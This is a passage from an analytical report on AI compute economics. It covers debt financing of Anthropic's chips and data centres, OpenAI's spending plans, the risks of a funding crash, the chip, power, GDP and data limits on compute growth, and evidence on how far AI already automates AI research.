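OpenAI's longer-term plans have also grown. In February it told investors it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute through 2030, and a July presentation raised the target to $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). The same presentation put OpenAI's total cash burn for 2026 to 2030 at $278 billion. OpenAI therefore expects customers to pay for most of the compute, and investors and lenders to cover the rest.

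OpenAI had more than $100 billion in cash in the third quarter, according to DonanımHaber's *Tahminin yüzde 80 üzerinde*, enough to cover its cash burn through 2027 if its forecasts hold. The five-year total leaves about $193 billion of burn for the following three years, or $64 billion a year, so the present reserve would run out during 2028. The forecasts also assume that revenue triples to $105 billion in 2027. If it only doubled to $70 billion and costs stayed the same, that year's burn would be $75 billion instead of $40 billion, and nearly all the cash would be gone by the end of 2027.

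Investors have become harder to persuade. OpenAI has been trying to raise $20 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation and has reportedly found about $15 billion. But Anthropic raised five times the target in the same season, so investors haven't necessarily turned against AI. They may prefer the company with the smaller losses.

### How Anthropic borrowed nearly $50 billion

In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces where the money came from. Lenders arranged much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply, so the case is a good test of whether they will lend against revenue that doesn't exist yet.

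Apollo, an investment firm, led a group of lenders that included Blackstone and several global banks. They committed $34.5 billion to AI XPV Platform, mostly to pay for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. Much of the lending is *private credit*, in which investment funds lend directly to a borrower instead of buying bonds on the public market. AI XPV Platform is a *special-purpose vehicle*, a company that exists only for this deal and keeps the chips, the lease and the debt separate from the participants' other business.

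The vehicle uses the loans to buy the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and gradually repay the debt. Lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so the debt never gets far ahead of the equipment that secures it. They expect to have lent about $24 billion by summer 2027.

The lenders fall into three groups, called tranches, with different claims on the money.

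| Tranche | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Broadcom helps Google make the TPUs and gains from every sale. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange for the chips to be sold. It must then cover what the A1 and A2 lenders are still owed, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. The B lenders get nothing until the other two groups are repaid in full. For example, if Anthropic defaulted with the whole debt outstanding and the chips sold for $18 billion, the A1 and A2 lenders would receive that $18 billion plus $12 billion from Broadcom, and the B lenders would receive nothing.

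The guarantee is worth roughly the 2.75 percentage point difference between A2 and B, or $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats the gap as an upper bound because the A2 lenders are also repaid first.

The buildings have separate loans. Five project companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of data centres, which they will lease to the cloud company Fluidstack. Fluidstack will supply the capacity to Anthropic. Google protects the lenders against part of their losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. At one site, Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf has committed to finishing the buildings, and Fluidstack will start paying rent on each when it is ready, under an initial ten-year lease. Google received the right to acquire TeraWulf shares in return for its support. The Lake Mariner debt still pays 7.75% interest, so its lenders evidently see risks that Google's promise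 doesn't remove, such as construction delays.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute, and Anthropic's case supports this well for the near term. Lenders committed more than five times Anthropic's annualised revenue, and some of them took $4.5 billion of risk with no guarantee. The sponsored article's claim that capital is the real bottleneck looks too strong for the leading developers, though it may be true of smaller companies.

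But only 13% of the money for the chips came without Broadcom's promise, so the deal mostly shows that lenders trust Broadcom. Anthropic is also unusually successful, and its revenue rose more than fivefold within months of the deal, so its experience is weak evidence of how lenders would treat a developer whose sales had stalled. Nobody has yet seen how these contracts work in a default.

### How far will lenders and suppliers go?

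Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to repeat the deal on a far larger scale, with more than 20 gigawatts for Anthropic, OpenAI and others through 2028. At the price of the first deal, 20 gigawatts would require up to $690 billion of debt. If Broadcom guaranteed the same share, it could be liable for up to $580 billion. Its actual peak exposure would be lower, because each guarantee shrinks as the developer makes its payments. Still, lenders would at some point have to consider whether Broadcom could cover its guarantees.

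Nvidia supports its customers too, and some couldn't buy its equipment without that backing, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs, so a guarantee that wins a $10 billion order leaves it ahead unless it later has to pay out more than about $7.5 billion. AMD went further and gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 10% of its shares for almost nothing. Storm calls such deals circular, because a supplier's money comes back to it as revenue. They can still finance real data centres, but they make demand look stronger than it would be if customers had to raise the money themselves.

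JPMorgan projected in 2025, according to figures quoted by Storm, that 122 gigawatts of new data centres would be built from 2026 to 2030 at a cost of $5 trillion to $7 trillion. The bank thought the large cloud companies' cash flow and the market for highly rated bonds could probably cover the $700 billion needed in 2026. By 2030 the need would exceed $1.4 trillion a year, more than those two sources could provide, and the industry would have to find others.

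Spending is already running ahead of that path. Growing from $700 billion in 2026 to $1.4 trillion in 2030 takes only 19% a year, which would put spending at about $830 billion in 2027. Bank of America's top estimate for that year is $1.16 trillion. If spending reached that estimate and then grew another 20%, it would hit JPMorgan's limit in 2028 instead of 2030. The limit isn't fixed, though, and investors have quickly been lending more. By mid-October 2026, AI-related borrowers had sold about $419 billion of dollar bonds, around 90% more than in all of 2025.

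### How the funding could fail

The most likely trigger is disappointing revenue. A developer signs its leases assuming that sales will double or triple, and can't pay if they don't. One such failure would be manageable, because Anthropic's or OpenAI's creditors would turn to the guarantors, which have large businesses of their own.

The danger is that the guarantees could all fall due together. Suppose a supplier guarantees ten deals of $10 billion, each with a 5% chance of default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of five or more defaults is about one in 16,000. But if all ten customers depend on the same demand for AI, and would all default in the same slump, there is a 5% chance that the supplier owes $100 billion. The average loss is the same in both cases, but a loss large enough to bankrupt a big supplier is much more likely in the second. The slump would also cut the supplier's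 sales just as it had to pay.

Lenders would then have to rely on the chips as collateral. Under Cottier and colleagues' depreciation rule, chips are worth 52% of their price after two years. A borrower who repays the full price in five equal yearly instalments still owes 60% of it at that point. If a glut of second-hand chips cut prices by a further 30%, a lender who seized the chips then would recover about 61% of what was owed. Storm raises the same concern about lending against hardware that may be obsolete within two or three years. Evidence since he wrote has counted against his prediction that customers wouldn't pay enough, but his concern about collateral doesn't depend on that prediction.

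Rental prices show how quickly the value of chips can change. In November 2026, one executive saw rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fall by 30% to 40% within weeks, according to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that some AI start-ups have been quietly trying to rent out servers they no longer need.

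The hourly rent for Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7% in November to $7.19, still well above the $4.55 of a year earlier, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. Part of the drop came from new American limits on Chinese customers, which left Asian data centres with spare capacity. Nvidia told investors in November that customers renewing rentals of its older Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice the original rate. So far, old chips have held their value much better than the depreciation rule implies.

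If lenders lost money on chips, they would charge more for new loans or stop lending. Developers that depend on borrowing would cancel projects, and the cloud companies would lose some of their biggest customers. Chip orders would then fall, weakening the suppliers that provide the remaining guarantees. Shareholders would be unlikely to replace the lost loans while prices were falling. The damage could also spread beyond AI. The economist Aleksandar Tomic told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if the technology companies sneeze, "the rest of the market would catch pneumonia".

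How much a crash would slow AI depends on when it came. If it came today, the large cloud companies could keep spending close to $800 billion a year from their own cash flow, or somewhat less after paying dividends and losing AI customers. The stock of chips would keep growing, but more slowly. If the crash came in late 2028 and current trends had continued until then, they would have to cut their capital expenditure by more than half.

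### What railways and fibre left behind

Investors have overbuilt before. In the 1840s, Britons put their savings into railway shares, and many lost heavily when prices collapsed, but trains still run on much of the track. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than their customers needed. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel had lent the telecoms companies money to buy equipment, and when those companies failed, the makers lost both the loans and the sales. Internet companies later used the cables cheaply.

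An AI crash would leave less behind, because chips age much faster than track or cable. The buildings and their power connections would last longer. Alphabet spends about 65% of its technical infrastructure budget on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years. The other 35% goes on data centres, with lives of seven to 40 years.

AI research might not suffer much in the first few years after a crash, because whoever bought the chips from bankrupt owners could train models at a fraction of the old cost. But the next, larger generation of data centres would be missing.

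### Would governments pay?

If investors gave up, governments could still have military reasons to continue, as Aschenbrenner and Martens expect. The United States is spending roughly $1 trillion on defence this fiscal year. Taking over the whole industry's investment would cost about another $1 trillion a year, and Congress seems very unlikely to agree to that outside a major war.

A single national project would be much easier to afford. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, a ten-gigawatt site, about ten times the size of the largest AI data centres today, would cost $380 billion. Spread over three years, that is about $127 billion a year, or 13% of the defence budget. One such project might be enough for an intelligence explosion, since only one developer has to reach the threshold.

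A government could also do what Broadcom did and guarantee loans, which costs nothing until a borrower defaults. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested in 2025 that the company might need a federal guarantee. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, responded that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession and that "we can't afford to go backwards". He later said he opposed bailouts for individual AI companies. That position would be hard to maintain in a crash, when the government might have to choose between rescuing a leading developer and letting its data centres stand idle.

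A government that funds AI to stay ahead of a rival needs to spend only enough to keep its lead. It might let its spending fall if the crash had also slowed the rival, or if officials had come to see the technology itself as a greater danger than the rival. State money therefore seems likely to sustain one or two leading projects, but not to keep the whole industry's budget multiplying every year.

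## When would compute growth have to slow down?

OpenAI has roughly quadrupled its computing power in each of the past two full years, while the chip industry has grown more slowly. This can continue only while OpenAI and its closest rivals take a rising share of the world's chips, and that share can't exceed 100%. Josh You makes this argument in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and it can be used to estimate roughly when the slowdown predicted by the cost argument would happen.

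### How the leaders outgrew the industry

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Some weren't running yet because servers take time to install. If the delay was three months, about 16 million were in operation, and if it was six months, about 12 million were. In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of how much compute the five developers with the most compute were using.

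| Developer | Compute in December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 6% |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 4% |
| All five | 6.13 million | 38% |

Some of these numbers are uncertain. Google DeepMind's, for example, could be between 1 million and 2.5 million, because outsiders don't know exactly how Google divides its chips between the laboratory, cloud customers and its other products. But most of the world's AI compute probably went elsewhere. Meta and Google use a lot of it to choose which posts and advertisements to show, and smaller developers and makers of image, biology and robotics models use much of the rest.

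Josh You's example starts with two leading developers that together hold 20% of the world's compute, slightly more than OpenAI and Anthropic had in the table. Their compute quadruples each year while the world's stock triples, so their share grows by a third each year. It reaches 27% after one year, 36% after two, 47% after three, 63% after four and 84% after five. After that, their compute can grow hardly any faster than the world's stock.

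Threefold annual growth in the world's computing power now looks too high an estimate. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and the world's total can't keep growing faster than the sales that add to it. If the total grows 2.5-fold a year, the two developers' share grows 1.6-fold a year and reaches 80% in three years instead of five.

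The two companies might never get 80% of the world's compute. Other companies hold much of it under long contracts, and Google and Meta won't give up the chips that run their advertising. The next table shows when the two companies would reach a ceiling of 50% or 80%, starting from 20% at the beginning of 2026.

| Highest share they can get | World compute grows 3× a year | World compute grows 2.5× a year |
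|---|---|---|
| 50% | Early 2029 | Late 2027 |
| 80% | Late 2030 | Late 2028 |

These dates don't account for competition among the leading developers. If all five quadrupled their compute every year, their combined share would pass 80% by the summer of 2027 or 2028.

Compute already seems to be getting scarcer. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, more than it had spent on all its compute in 2025. That deal let Anthropic grow without any increase in the world's supply of chips, but few rivals have a spare data centre to rent out.

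### What fourfold growth would cost

Once the leaders can't increase their share of the industry's compute, their compute can quadruple each year only if the industry's total does too. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.49 times as much chip performance as the year before, so spending would have to grow 4 ÷ 1.49, or about 2.7-fold, a year. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital expenditure about 1.7-fold a year. Multiplied by 1.49, that gives the 2.5-fold growth in compute sold.

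Josh You suggests starting from $1 trillion of AI capital expenditure in 2027. The table compares fourfold growth in compute with the industry's present 2.5-fold growth. It assumes that world output is $110 trillion in 2027 and grows 3% a year. The $110 trillion figure fits his estimate that $1 trillion is almost 1% of world output.

| Year | Spending if compute grows 4× a year | Share of world output | Spending if compute grows 2.5× a year | Share of world output |
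|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1 trillion | 0.9% | $1 trillion | 0.9% |
| 2028 | $2.7 trillion | 2.4% | $1.7 trillion | 1.5% |
| 2029 | $7.2 trillion | 6% | $2.9 trillion | 2.5% |
| 2030 | $19 trillion | 16% | $4.9 trillion | 4% |
| 2031 | $52 trillion | 42% | $8.4 trillion | 7% |
| 2032 | $139 trillion | 109% | $14 trillion | 11% |

In early 2024 Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure, and investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. On the fourfold path, the industry would spend that much in 2029 alone. The world invests roughly a quarter of its output, including in houses, roads and factories, and AI would take nearly two thirds of that investment in 2030. By 2032, AI would cost more than the world produces. A better estimate of world output would barely change these dates, because an economy 10% larger would delay them by only about five weeks.

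Growth of 2.5-fold would reach the same limit a few years later. Spending would still reach 4% of world output in 2030 and 11% in 2032.

Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, calls this limit running out of GDP. His paper *Running out of GDP: Straight lines to long timelines* was still forthcoming in September 2026, when he and his co-authors listed the idea among the best evidence against an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues write that productivity may not grow fast enough to support continued investment in AI research. Once AI takes as large a share of output as society will allow, spending can grow only as fast as output. Compute would still grow, at that rate multiplied by the improvement in chips.

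| Yearly growth of world output | Yearly growth of compute |
|---|---|
| 3% | 1.5× |
| 10% | 1.6× |
| 30% | 1.9× |
| 168% | 4× |

For compute to keep quadrupling each year, the world economy would have to grow 2.7-fold annually. Even growth of 30% a year, about ten times the normal rate, would not be enough for compute to double each year.

AI might speed up the economy. Cunningham and colleagues extend the loop between a firm's revenue and its chips to the whole economy, where higher output pays for more compute. If chip prices stayed the same, this loop could accelerate without better algorithms if 1% more compute raised output by more than 1%. Since chips are getting better, an increase of about 0.7% would be enough to keep compute growing fourfold.

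Recent experience is nowhere near that. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Even if the economy had grown 3% that year and AI had caused all of the growth, each 1% of extra compute would have added less than 0.03% to output. The effect may well be larger once companies learn to use the systems they have bought. But the loop works today because it runs through the revenue of a few companies, which can multiply for years while those companies are small compared with the economy. It will stop working this way once their spending becomes a large part of world output.

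### Chips and memory

Factories couldn't supply the chips for the fourfold path anyway. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that upgrading an existing chip factory takes about two years, partly because the machines, mostly from the Dutch company ASML, take 12 to 18 months to arrive. A new state-of-the-art factory takes four to five years, including permits. Companies would have had to start building the factories for 2030 in 2025 or 2026, when they were planning for much slower growth.

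Within those limits, output can rise quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs, 65% more than in the previous quarter. The newer chips were also more powerful, so their total computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. That is a tenth of all the AI compute that the industry had sold by the end of 2025. But Epoch AI also sees some evidence that growth in new capacity has been slowing since 2024, though it isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips.

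The best-known case for continued growth is Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024). It projects that by 2030 there will be enough chips for a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, even after several laboratories have divided the supply and set part of it aside for customers. Its estimates range from 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, or 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents.

The largest run in Epoch AI's records, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, it will reach the bottom of the forecast's range in late 2028, the central estimate in early 2030 and the top in spring 2031. So the forecast supports growth until about 2030, but it is also consistent with a stop in 2028.

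AI chips also need fast memory, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make almost all of it. Memory matters especially when a model works as an agent, carrying out long tasks on its own, because the chip has to keep fetching what the model has already read and written. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity for this kind of work grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, on an index that accounts for memory and the connections between chips. Plain computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. The chips that reached the market were therefore not short of memory, but the index doesn't measure how many more chips the industry would have sold with plentiful memory.

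### Power, sites and neighbours

The fourfold path requires $19 trillion of data centres in 2030 alone. At Epoch AI's price of $38 billion per gigawatt, they would need about 500 gigawatts of power, enough for 500 million American homes, more than three times as many as there are. Large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build, though Epoch AI expects the AI industry's demand to keep build times to two or three years.

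Better chips let computing power grow faster than electricity use. Since 2024, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI, while the record for electrical power has doubled every ten months, according to its *AI data centers*. At that rate, the largest site's demand for electricity still more than doubles each year.

Developers can't quickly replace a site that has power. Epoch AI points out that such a site is valuable because it has a large grid connection, finished permits, equipment on order and a builder ready to start. Anthropic's recent expansion used five sites from several developers, so construction could proceed in parallel instead of waiting for one company to prepare them all.

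A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, so most of the capacity that will open before late 2028 is already under construction. Current plans suggest that growth in the size of the largest data centres will slow slightly. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana to become the largest in January 2028, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents. If the size of the largest site kept doubling every seven months, it would reach about 5 million by then. This is only weak evidence of a slowdown, because Epoch AI's catalogue covers an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, and a developer can train one model across several sites.

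Local opposition has also begun to stop projects. Cunningham and colleagues cite reporting by *The Economist* that it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centres in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth over three years. The four largest cloud companies spend $85 billion in about six weeks at this year's rate. A developer can often move to another county or country, but it then has to queue again for permits and electricity. So far opposition has been a nuisance for the industry as a whole, but it could become a real limit if state or national governments backed it.

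### Do bigger projects slow growth by taking longer?

In its essay on lead times, Epoch AI argues that construction times also limit growth. The lead time between planning a new model and releasing it gets longer as the project gets larger.

| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
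| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

In an economic model called GATE, the best policy is to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately. A mistake on that scale would be ruinous, so investors are more likely to pay in stages, as Shulman suggested. Each tenfold increase in investment adds roughly a year to the time needed to build, so investors would wait longer at each stage to see what the new model earns.

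Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI, which in 2025 had more than $15 billion worth of compute and was increasing it about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have $1 trillion worth in about 2030, but longer lead times would delay this until about 2035. A simple version of the calculation gives almost the same date. A 2.2-fold increase is about a third of a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale, so each increase adds four months to the lead time. If the first takes 12 months, the next four take 16, 20, 24 and 28. Getting from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes a little more than five such increases, or just over nine years.

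The result is sensitive to how quickly lead times grow. According to the essay, a tenfold increase might add only four months, in which case the same calculation gives early 2032.

Events since have mostly gone against the forecast. OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026, whereas the essay's argument implied growth of less than 2.2-fold. In 2025 Epoch AI expected Hyperion to take until late 2029 or 2030, but it now expects the site to be the world's largest by the start of 2028. Determined builders can also move much faster than usual. For example, xAI completed the first stage of Colossus in 122 days.

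The argument's weak point is its assumption that investors wait for results before funding more compute. A shipyard that takes four years to build a ship can still double its launches every year if it doubles the number of ships it starts every year. Anthropic has signed some $895 billion of contracts without waiting to see what its current data centres will earn. While investors are this confident, developers facing long lead times must order early, but their growth needn't slow. After a disappointment, investors would probably insist on seeing results again, and the recovery could then take years.

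### Longer runs and more data

Epoch AI finds that the length of training runs for frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. But a long run commits the developer to the chips and algorithms it had at the start, so beyond a certain length the developer would do better to wait for improved ones.

Suppose a developer wants the best possible model on a fixed release date. If it starts L years before that date, the effective compute of the run is proportional to

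L × e^(−gL)

where g is the combined growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and chip performance per dollar. The first factor rises with the length of the run. The second falls, because an earlier start means worse algorithms and chips. The product is largest when L = 1/g. If algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

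A 17-month run would use twice as much chip time as a run of the best length but produce about a quarter less effective compute. A three-month run would already achieve two thirds of the maximum, so effective compute grows more slowly than chip time as runs get longer. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year. At that rate, the best length falls to under five months. AI that sped up research would therefore make long training runs less attractive.

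Epoch AI expects frontier training runs to reach the limit on their length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once, or by moving chips from experiments to the final run. They can also add new chips during a run, which makes the limit less strict than the formula implies.

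Training with more compute also requires more data. *Slowdown After 2028* considers models that, like DeepSeek V3, activate only a small part of their network for each word. Such a model may learn best from about 240 tokens for every active parameter, compared with about 20 for older models. A run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would then need 400 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, held about 240 trillion before 2023, including text that developers filter out.

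Developers can repeat the same data about five times without much harm, and the amount of data they need grows only with the square root of compute. Five passes through the whole archive would provide enough data for a run nine times larger, or about 3.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, this would delay a data shortage by less than a year and a half. Epoch AI was more optimistic in 2024. It estimated that the indexed web held 500 trillion words of text and would grow by half by 2030, and that images, video and audio might triple the total supply. Developers could still buy chips during a data shortage, but they would have less reason to.

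### Which limit comes first?

Published forecasts range from a slowdown that should already have begun to none before 2030.

| Source | When compute growth slows |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's lead-time essay | Soon after 2025 |
| Josh You | Within a few years of 2026, unless AI transforms the economy |
| Whitfill and colleagues, using OpenAI's 2025 spending forecasts | After about 2028 |
| *Slowdown After 2028* | After 2028 |
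| Epoch AI's dashboard, November 2026 | Not before 2030 |

Epoch AI's work appears at both ends of the range, partly because its researchers disagree and partly because they are measuring different things. The dashboard's trends include the compute used in the largest training runs. A developer can keep increasing that for a while, even when growth in its total compute slows, by using a larger share of its chips for the final run. Josh You's analysis and the lead-time essay cover a developer's total compute, which is also needed to run experiments and serve customers.

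OpenAI's plans suggest a slowdown. They are the most ambitious that any company has published, but they wouldn't quadruple its compute every year until 2030. The company wants "low double-digit" gigawatts of data centres in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. If that means 12, its power capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year, and its compute somewhat faster because newer chips use less energy per computation. OpenAI also plans to spend $856 billion on compute. If that covers 2026 to 2030, starts with this year's $50 billion and grows steadily, spending will rise by about 64% a year. With chips improving at their present rate, the money would buy about 2.5 times as much compute each year, the rate at which the industry is already growing.

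The limit on how long a training run can last will probably slow compute growth first, in about 2027, but its effect is small. The supply of chips and powered sites matters much more. It already affects rental prices and is likely to slow the leading developers' compute growth from fourfold towards 2.5-fold a year in 2028 or 2029. The last limit would be world output. If spending kept growing by 70% a year, AI's share of the economy would become hard to sustain in the early 2030s, and compute growth would then fall towards 1.5-fold a year.

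This order is more certain than the dates. If OpenAI and Anthropic could obtain 80% of the world's compute and the world's stock kept tripling, they could keep quadrupling their own until late 2030. If lenders lost confidence, the slowdown could come in any earlier year. Either way, the companies couldn't afford fourfold growth through the early 2030s if the economy grew at close to its normal rate.

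### What a flat budget still buys

Josh You sees no reason to expect compute growth to stop abruptly in 2029, even if spending levels off. A company that spends the same amount every year still adds new chips to the ones it has, and each year's chips are better than the last.

Suppose the industry's purchases of compute have been growing 2.5-fold a year, and then its budget stops growing. If chips keep improving by 49% a year and old chips stay in use, the total stock of compute grows as follows.

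| Years after the budget stops growing | Compute with a flat budget | Compute if the budget had kept growing by 70% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 6 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 16 |
| 5 | 13 | 98 |

Even if chips stopped improving at the same moment, the stock of chips would triple in about four years, because most would be new and few would need replacing. If each chip lasted five years, growth would then stop.

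A fourfold increase in compute has recently taken OpenAI a year. With a flat budget and improving chips, it would take about two and a half years, and the next fourfold increase would take about three.

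## Will AI that can do AI research arrive before the slowdown?

If AI can already do AI research by 2028 or 2029, a compute slowdown in those years would come too late to stop an intelligence explosion from starting. But people use "doing AI research" for three different things:

- *Assisted research*: AI makes human researchers faster, but they still direct the work and check it.
- *Automated coding*: AI does all the programming. People still choose the questions, design the experiments and decide what the results mean.
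- *Automated research*: AI can replace the researchers. Cunningham and colleagues call research automatable only if the AI also costs no more than the people.

Automating coding alone would speed up research only modestly. Suppose a researcher spends 40% of her time on code. If AI did all of it instantly, she would finish projects about 1.7 times as fast, because the other 60% of the work would remain. To make her ten times as fast, AI would have to do 90% of her work instantly. An intelligence explosion therefore requires AI that can do all or nearly all of the research.

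### What AI does in the laboratories today

Automated coding is the closest of the three to completion. Some research staff at leading companies now delegate all their coding to AI, according to Chan and colleagues. The best systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days, up from seconds in 2023.

OpenAI went further in September 2026 and announced that it had an automated "research intern". Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, used the term for GPT-6 Astra, according to the newsletter Latent Space. By OpenAI's definition, an intern does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set priorities. Such an intern does more than code but falls well short of replacing researchers. OpenAI relied on its own measurements. People had to step in on more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that its agents completed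 successfully.

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its research and development Claude "leads", which Chan and colleagues describe as work that AI completes by itself with only high-level supervision. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the figure reached 26% in August 2026. It had been 1% in March. However, Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and Claude's share of the work may differ from its share of the progress, because Claude could lead a quarter of all projects and still contribute little to the few that matter most.

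The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Anthropic let METR's researchers interview staff and see internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Growth in compute didn't explain the change. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though it was very unsure of that share. It estimated that the new pace was 1.3 to 3 times the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*.

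METR's evidence has weaknesses. Before the report was published, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. Anthropic's test index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later speed-up look larger than it was.

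The report also gives reason to be cautious about staff surveys. In informal polls, some Anthropic employees thought the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, yet the company's progress only doubled. Other delays may limit the benefit of faster individual work, or people may overestimate how much AI helps them. Cunningham and colleagues cite other surveys in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times and users of Claude Mythos Preview reported gains of about four times.

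METR found that Anthropic's researchers still use Claude mainly as an assistant. According to Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, METR thinks AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. This is compatible with the 26% figure if people still lead the most important work. But METR saw signs that AI's independent contributions could soon matter more.

Other tests of independent work have gone badly for AI. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Two papers are a small sample, and the original authors may have preferred their own approach. Opus 4.8 is no longer a leading model.

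Six newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, also failed when Epoch AI tested them in November 2026 on real tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Epoch AI studies AI rather than building frontier models, so these results are only indirect evidence about research at OpenAI or Anthropic. But Chan and colleagues report a similar gap at OpenAI, where GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

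Taken together, the evidence puts the leading companies well into assisted research and close to automated coding. None of it shows automated research.

### Dating automation by the compute it needs

Forecasters have two main ways to predict when AI will be able to do AI research. They can estimate how much compute training such a system would take and when someone will have that much, or they can extrapolate the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete.

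Tom Davidson took the compute approach in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for Open Philanthropy. He first estimated how much compute it would take, with the algorithms of the early 2020s, to train AI that could do all human cognitive work. His central guess was 10³⁶ FLOP, about two billion times the compute used to train Grok 4. He then projected spending, chip performance per dollar and algorithmic efficiency to estimate when developers would meet that requirement.

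Davidson's framework also allows for partial automation. He guessed that AI able to do a fifth of the tasks, weighted by economic value, would need about ten thousand times less compute than AI able to do all of them. The less capable AI would already speed up research and attract investment, so the last steps toward full automation would come faster than the first.

The weakest part of the method is its estimate of how much compute such a system would need. Nobody has trained one, and the estimate relies on uncertain comparisons with the human brain, so it could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. AI that only does AI research may also need less compute than AI that does all cognitive work.

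This kind of forecast can also go wrong by misjudging how fast algorithms improve. Ajeya Cotra's earlier model, which used the same approach, originally gave a median date of around 2050 for transformative AI. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that this may have been more than a decade too late because she underestimated progress in algorithms and data.

### How fast does the requirement fall?

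The main reply to the cost argument is that the compute needed for a fixed capability keeps falling. Suppose a capability would take 10³⁰ FLOP to train today, 2,000 times as much as the Grok 4 run. If the requirement falls by a factor of three each year, then in five years the same capability will take about eight times as much compute as Grok 4 did. Developers could then reach it even if their budgets had grown very little.

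Researchers disagree widely about how fast the requirement falls. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI essay, collected estimates, including those from two papers he wrote with colleagues and one by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The table also includes Ho's best guess and the estimate from Whitfill and colleagues.

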